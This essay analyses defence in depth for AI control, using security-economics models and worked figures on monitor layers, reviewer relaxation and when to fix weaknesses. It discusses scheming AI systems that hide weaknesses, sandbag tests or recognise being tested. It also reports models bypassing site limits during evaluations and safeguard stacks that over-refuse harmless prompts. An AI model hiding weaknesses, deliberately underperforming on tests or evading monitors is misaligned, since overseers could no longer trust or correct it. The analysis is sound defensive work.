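Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts, first separately and then as a stack. In the separate tests, at least one safeguard refused 60% of the prompts. That figure would have been 81% if the safeguards had refused prompts independently, but their refusals overlapped. The stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change how the protected model produces its answer, and Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the safeguards' effects on one another. On another 400 harmless prompts, the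 stack refused all but two.

These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the 100 prompts were counterparts to harmful ones and the model refused 8% of them even without safeguards. The company would still have given up a lot of usefulness for little protection, since five of the seven safeguards barely changed the attacker's success rate.

If a fourth layer's flags give the existing reviewer so much more to read that the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 20%, the new layer has to stop half of the attacks the other layers miss to keep the overall miss rate from rising.

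### When extra protection backfires

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) describes three mechanisms in Sagan's argument: an added part can cause a failure that brings down the whole system, people do less when others share the job, and people take more risks when they feel better protected.

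Aircraft engines illustrate the first mechanism. A second engine makes it less likely that the aircraft will lose all power, but each engine also adds a chance of a fire that could destroy the aircraft even if the others still work. With enough engines, the added risk of fire outweighs the benefit.

The same trade-off applies to control layers. An AI monitor may need access to the confidential files it protects, which gives an adversary another system to attack. Suppose a new layer adds a probability h that an attempt succeeds through the layer itself. The more layers a route already has, the smaller h must be for another layer to be worth adding. On an unguarded route, a first layer that misses 10% of attempts is worth adding for any h below 90%. A fourth such layer cuts the main route's joint miss rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, so it is worth adding only if h is below 0.09%.

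The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. That figure leaves out the thefts guards prevented, so it doesn't show that they do more harm than good.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated the three mechanisms in a model where managers keep hiring guards until security reaches a target. Security improved at first, then fell before reaching the target, because the managers hired guards without expanding their capacity to vet and supervise them. More infiltrators got in, and managers responded to the drop in security by hiring still more guards. Shirking made this worse. Feeling safe and taking more risks did not cause a decline by itself, but it made the system easier for an infiltrator to disrupt. The result depends on the assumption that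 supervision stays fixed while hiring continues. A company adding AI monitors could take the equivalent precaution by expanding its testing of monitors along with their number.

### When people rely on one another

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives an example of the second mechanism. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but we can't tell from the crash whether fewer would have done better.

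Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, works out when the effect is strong enough to matter. Each of n people checks for the same error, which occurs with probability e. Each chooses a miss rate p, at a cost c(p) in effort, and pays a penalty B if the error gets past everyone. Each person therefore minimises

e × pⁿ × B + c(p)

when all n choose the same miss rate, treating the others' miss rates as given. In equilibrium, e × pⁿ⁻¹ × B = −c′(p). As the group grows, each member's own vigilance makes less difference to whether the error gets through, so everyone's miss rate rises.

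Adding checkers lowers the joint miss rate pⁿ only if the absolute value of p × c″(p)/c′(p) is greater than 1, meaning that the effort needed to cut a checker's miss rate further rises steeply as that rate falls. If the absolute value equals 1, extra checkers make no difference, and if it is less than 1, they raise the joint miss rate.

In this made-up example it equals 2:

| Reviewers | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if nobody relaxed |
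|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 18% | 0.56% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.40% | 0.0001% |

The second reviewer still helps, but only as much as cutting the first reviewer's miss rate from 3.2% to 1%. Training or better tools might achieve that without a second salary. The company could also make reviewers less likely to relax by planting test cases and scoring each reviewer separately, because a colleague's catches then wouldn't improve a reviewer's own score. Adding a second automatic filter doesn't make the first less careful, so Cheng's argument applies only to the human layers.

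How much people relax in practice is an empirical question. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows that Sagan's illustration depends heavily on its assumptions. Sagan assumed that one guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 84% effective together, five are 56% effective and six are useless. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, five guards are 92% effective and six are 91%. If the factor is 0.95, six are over 99% effective.

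Bunn considers the multiplicative version more plausible, since many sites employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't think each one is worthless. Adding guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might give them a reason to stay. Bunn also notes that a larger team can require two people for each critical task, so that no insider can cause a disaster alone. But managers who expand a team in a hurry may overwork the existing staff or relax background checks.

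Bunn recommends using data from mock attacks to find out how a guard force's effectiveness changes with its size. A company could do the same with reviewers by giving planted attempts to one, two or three of them and comparing how often every reviewer given an attempt misses it. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably relax less than usual, so the test should take place during ordinary work.

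Norman points out that when security gets in the way of work, the most dedicated employees find a way round it, such as propping open locked doors or writing down passwords that are hard to remember. This problem can affect every layer. In the running example, a slow release process with several layers could be why people still use the old file-sharing tool. Adding a fourth layer to the main route would give them another reason to keep that side route open.

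### One strong layer or many weak ones

OscarD argues that one highly secure layer can be better than many weak ones, because a capable adversary may get past any number of weak layers. In OscarD's example, no number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a state-backed hacker who uses software flaws that nobody else knows about. Extra layers can also interfere with one another and make mistakes in a safety argument harder to find.

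One strong layer can stop more attacks than many weak ones if the weak layers miss most of what a strong adversary sends. Ten independent layers that each miss 90% of its attempts together let through 35%. A single layer that misses 5% does better than 28 of them combined.

A single strong layer is also better against an attacker that learns. Three independent layers that each let through 10% of attempts together let through 1 in 1,000, the same as one layer that lets through 0.1%. With a detection rate of 5%, however, a learning attacker has a 33% chance of getting through the three layers but only a 2% chance of getting through the single one. The defender would need eleven of the 10% layers to do as well as the one strong layer.

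A commenter on the essay, zeshen, replied that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a good one may fail, and that this doesn't justify making either weaker. In zeshen's account, they don't see defence in depth as a choice between many leaky barriers and one good one. OscarD answered that resources are limited, so a defender has to choose between a few stronger layers and a larger number of weaker ones.

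zeshen's reply is right when the second barrier takes little away from the first. Withdrawing an agent's access to files it doesn't need, for instance, doesn't use up the money or skills that go into improving a monitor. OscarD's answer is right when both would come out of the same budget, and the better choice then depends on what more money buys. A second independent 10% layer cuts the joint miss rate to 1%. Doubling the spending on the first layer is therefore better only if it cuts that layer's miss rate from 10% to below 1%. Against a learning attacker, with a detection rate of 5%, it only has to cut the miss rate to below about 4.3%.

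Returns often diminish as a defender spends more on one layer, which favours spreading the money across layers. OscarD notes that the opposite can hold at a small scale. With only one researcher, for example, it may be better to have that person work on a single layer.

The best reason to add another layer behind a strong one is that the strong one may be weaker than anyone thinks. OscarD accepts this, noting that even carefully checked software can contain an unknown flaw. Suppose a layer seems to miss 0.1% of attempts but has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that lets everything through. The overall chance that an attempt gets through is then 2.1%. Improving the layer's apparent miss rate to 0.01% lowers that chance only to 2.0%, whereas adding a second layer that misses 10% of attempts and doesn't share the flaw lowers it to 0.21%.

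But the second layer has to stop the adversary that finds the flaw. If it misses 90% of that adversary's attempts, the overall chance falls only to 1.9%. Halving the chance of a hidden flaw, for instance by paying outside experts to look for one, would lower the overall chance to 1.1%.

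## Deciding what to fix before a failure and what to fix after it

Experts who look for flaws may find more than a company can afford to fix, and nobody can be sure which ones an adversary would use. The company could fix them all in advance, or fix the likeliest and repair the rest only if somebody exploits them. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) work out when the second policy is better. The defender in their model can respond to each attack, unlike the defenders in Varian's model, who choose their efforts once.

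### A defender who can repair

The defender owns an asset that faces n threats. Each threat is a route that the defender can block with one layer, which stops every attempt but costs money each round. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest unblocked threat if it brings in more than it costs. The defender sees which threat the attacker used and can block it before the next round.

The attacker knows what each attack costs, but the defender only has estimates. The true costs follow a bell curve around these estimates, with a standard deviation that measures the defender's uncertainty.

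In the published example, the asset is worth $1 million and earns $50,000 a round for 25 rounds. The expected attack costs of the 25 threats rise in steps of $1,000 from $15,000 to $39,000. A successful attack takes $25,000 from the defender, so threats that cost the attacker more than that are harmless. An uncertainty of 1 means a standard deviation of $1,000.

| Uncertainty | Defences bought with one chance | Rounds with a successful attack | Starting defences if repair is possible | Rounds with a successful attack |
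|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

As uncertainty grows, a defender with only one chance to buy defences first buys an extra one as insurance, then stops buying any. At an uncertainty of 4, twelve defences would cost $18,600 a round and still leave a 66% chance that some profitable threat is open. The attacker would use that threat in every round, so the defender does better to buy nothing and lose $25,000 a round.

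The twelfth threat shows why waiting can be cheaper. At an uncertainty of 1, it has a 16% chance of being profitable for the attacker. Blocking it from the start costs about $52,500 over 25 rounds. A defender who leaves it open and can repair it has a 16% chance of losing $25,000 once and then paying for the defence, so the average total cost is about $12,000. If repair were impossible, the attacker could use the threat in all 25 rounds, and the average loss would be about $99,000.

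At this level of uncertainty, the defender who can repair suffers more attacks but pays less overall. Defences and losses total about $16,900 a round, compared with $19,200 for the defender with one chance. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are side effects of a sensible policy, not engineering failures.

The pattern matters more than the exact starting numbers. The original model only approximates the number of profitable threats left open, as Woods and Simpson (2018) explain in *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments*. An exact calculation with the same inputs makes ten starting defences slightly cheaper than nine, at about $16,500 a round.

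Waiting is less attractive if each repair has a sunk cost, such as retraining a model or stopping work to rebuild a system. With an uncertainty of 1 and no sunk costs, starting with either nine or eleven defences costs about $425,000 over the 25 rounds. But the defender makes an average of 1.5 repairs when starting with nine defences and only 0.2 when starting with eleven. If each repair has a sunk cost of $30,000, the total rises to about $470,000 for nine defences and $430,000 for eleven. When sunk costs are very high, the defender may do best to leave the weakness open and accept further attacks.

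### How UK card fraud moved

Böhme and Moore apply the model to payment cards. When UK banks replaced signatures with chips and PIN codes, fraud in shops fell as expected, but criminals switched to routes without the new check faster than the banks had predicted. Criminals copied UK cards and withdrew cash from foreign machines that lacked the protection, or used stolen card details to buy things remotely. Many banks then issued devices that checked PINs for online payments too.

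Remote purchases are still the weakest link. They accounted for £423.5 million of the £594.9 million lost to card fraud in 2025, and counterfeit cards for only £4.7 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Banks now also send customers one-time passcodes, but criminals trick them into revealing the codes.

A similar shift has happened among scams in which victims make the payment themselves. Checking the name on an account can help stop scams that redirect a payment meant for somebody else. Their share of these losses fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. The check is less useful when the victim means to pay the fraudster, such as for a fake investment, and losses of that kind rose 35% in 2025.

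People also shop and bank online more than they used to, so these figures don't show how much of the new fraud came from criminals who had switched from the old kinds. The repairs did some good, since card fraud fell by about a third as a share of card spending between 2016 and 2025.

Banks can wait until card fraud occurs to fix the weakness behind it, because they usually notice the failures, survive them and learn from them. Customers see payments they didn't make, the average loss per case is £158, and the payment record shows how the criminal used the card. An AI company can't count on noticing a failure, surviving it or learning from it.

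### Failures that cannot be undone

*The Days Before Zero Day*, by Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, lists the conditions under which spending less at first is the better choice in the model. The defender must be able to make repairs, be uncertain which threats are easiest to exploit, and be able to change its defences without a large sunk cost. Successful attacks must also not be catastrophic.

That last condition is the hardest to meet in AI control. A defender who waits is almost certain to be breached. In the published example, the chance of at least one successful attack is 93% at an uncertainty of 1 and 99.7% at an uncertainty of 4. Suppose instead that the first successful attack destroys the whole asset and ends the game. With the other inputs unchanged, the best policy is then very different:

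| Uncertainty | Starting defences if losses are limited and repair is possible | Starting defences if the first success destroys the asset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 17 |
| 8 | 3 | None, because the asset is not worth operating |

More uncertainty now calls for more protection at the start instead of less. At an uncertainty of 4, the 17 defences cost $30,600 of the $50,000 that the asset earns each round, and they still leave an 8% chance of losing everything. At an uncertainty of 8, the defender would lose money on average with any number of defences, so the best policy is to keep the system off until the defender knows more.

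The same company may face both kinds of loss. It can apologise and fix the process if an agent sends an internal memo to the wrong team, but it cannot undo the leak if an agent releases a model's trained parameters.

A failure that the company survives may also be much worse for other people. Böhme and Moore warn that their model includes only the defender's losses. If each successful attack in the example also cost outsiders $75,000, the total over 25 rounds at an uncertainty of 1 would be about $537,000 with nine starting defences and $440,000 with eleven. A defender counting only its own costs would see almost no difference.

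### Failures that nobody sees

In the model, the defender notices every successful attack. The detection rate used earlier was for failed attempts. At an uncertainty of 1, if the defender never noticed a successful attack, starting with nine defences would cost about $36,000 a round ($12,600 for defences and $23,400 in losses), while having no defences would cost only $25,000. Starting with nine and repairing is better than buying twelve and never repairing only if the defender has at least about a 37% chance of noticing each successful attack.

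Real failures can go unseen for a long time. The earliest break-in that Anthropic found in its test records happened in April, but its review began only on July 23, 2026. If a round lasts a week, the weakness behind that break-in was open for at least twelve rounds before anyone could start to repair it.

A period without attacks is also weaker evidence of security than it is in Böhme and Moore's model. Their attacker takes every profit as soon as it can, so a single round without an attack proves that no profitable threat is open. A scheming AI system might pass up small gains to avoid revealing a weakness that it could use later for a bigger one. A company that sees no failures can't tell whether its defences are complete, its monitoring is poor or its adversary is waiting.

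Still, real use reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It sees the episode as support for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and learning from their use.

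The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approved of the pause but argued that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Suppose, for example, that a system has 20 weaknesses and only ten cause failures that anybody notices. After the developer repairs those ten, the incident reports will stop, but the other ten will remain, and they are the ones most useful to an adversary that wants to stay hidden.

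Limited access is still a good way to make early failures survivable, especially failures caused by mistakes or by adversaries that don't plan ahead. It works less well against a model that can tell when the stakes are low.

### Working out what to repair

In Böhme and Moore's model, the defender learns exactly which threat the attacker used, and the repair always works. If a real company blocks the wrong thing, the attacker can repeat the attack, much as if nobody had noticed it. At an uncertainty of 1, a company that notices 60% of successful attacks but understands only half of those well enough to repair the right weakness would have done better to buy twelve defences at the start.

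Understanding a failure can take more work than noticing it. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found two recurring problems: the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Neither problem is specific to one test, so correcting a single faulty set-up would not have removed it. Anthropic also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, at least eight weeks to investigate independently.

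A company that doesn't fully understand the cause of a failure can choose a broader fix. By the end of August, Anthropic had installed a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Unlike a classifier, removing access also closes routes that nobody has listed, but the company then learns less about how its models behave on the real internet.

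Repairs can also go out of date. In Böhme and Moore's model, attack costs never change, so a defender who has blocked every profitable threat stays safe. If better AI halved the attack costs in the example, all 25 threats would be profitable. Blocking them all would cost $55,000 a round, more than the asset earns.

Firms can also learn from one another's failures. Woods and Simpson extend the model to four firms with the same insurer, which can tell each firm what happened to the others. Sharing this information can raise every firm's income, especially when the firms spend little on security or are very uncertain about the threats. But the benefit depends on how much their defences differ. If all four leave themselves open to the same threats, the attacker uses the same one against each of them, and they learn the same thing from each attack.

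The extension assumes that a weakness is equally easy to exploit at every firm, which makes sharing look more useful than it may be. This assumption is reasonable for weaknesses in software that AI companies have in common, but less so for weaknesses in how a particular model behaves. Sharing also doesn't help the first victim, so it can't replace protection against a failure that nobody could survive.

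### When tests can replace failures

Tests can reveal a weakness without the loss. Heitzenrater and colleagues add design reviews and software tests before the first round. These make the defender's estimates more accurate and also remove easy attacks, so fewer threats remain profitable. In their example, uncertainty starts at 16, each review costs $3,000 on the earlier scale, and each test costs $1,000:

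| Reviews and tests before release | Starting defences | Income left per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $25,100 |
| 1 review, 1 test | 5 | $34,500 |
| 8 reviews, 24 tests | 3 | $44,600 |
| 25 reviews, 25 tests | 3 | $42,600 |

Heitzenrater and colleagues label the last column "return on security investment", but its figures match the income left per round after losses and all security spending. Even one review and one test leave the defender better off than perfect knowledge of the original threats would, at $33,500 a round, because reviewing and testing also make attacks harder. Too much testing wastes money. The results assume that the company correctly fixes every flaw it finds.

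Testing is worth even more in the version of the game where a successful attack destroys the asset. In that version, an uncertainty of 8 made the asset not worth operating. If tests found every profitable threat, the defender would need about eleven defences on average and keep about $33,800 a round, so it could afford to spend up to about $845,000 on the tests. But the tests have to be very thorough. If they found each profitable threat with 95% probability, there would be a 42% chance of missing at least one. At 99%, the chance would still be 10%.

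By October 2026, OpenAI had widened its monitoring of internal AI agents after a three-week outside test, which Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company also used its strongest models to attack the closed environments where it trains new ones, then resumed training with stronger defences.

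Tests like these can replace a real failure if the testers try to succeed, are at least as capable as the adversary, and know as much about the layers as it does. A scheming model might deliberately test poorly, so a company should not rely only on the kind of model it wants to contain.

If a committed tester gets past a layer, the company knows that the layer needs repair, whether or not its own model would attack it. Tests of the model's own conduct are a weaker substitute, since the model may recognise that it is being tested.

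### Deciding about a single weakness

For one weakness, the choice comes down to a short calculation. Let p be the chance that somebody exploits it if the company leaves it open. Fixing it now costs F, and fixing it later costs an extra S. Each failure costs L, and each has a probability w of leading to the right repair, so a weakness that somebody exploits causes 1/w failures on average. Waiting costs p(L/w + F + S), so the company should fix the weakness now if

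p > F/(F + S + L/w)

Here are some made-up cases, with all costs in days of work and S set to zero:

| Weakness | F | L | w | Fix it now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends memos to the wrong team, and staff usually notice | 10 | 2 | 90% | 82% |
| The same weakness, but staff rarely notice | 10 | 2 | 5% | 20% |
| A flaw in the permission limit exposes confidential files | 60 | 1,000 | 50% | 2.9% |
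| The old file-sharing tool exposes confidential files | 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.05% |

The first weakness can probably wait, but even a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody exploits the file-sharing tool justifies removing it now.

The formula assumes that the company can keep operating after a failure. If it can't, its only choices are to fix the weakness or not run the system. The formula also treats each weakness separately, but a searcher who finds one route closed will try another, as the card criminals did. Each repair therefore raises p for the remaining weaknesses, and some that could previously wait may now need fixing.
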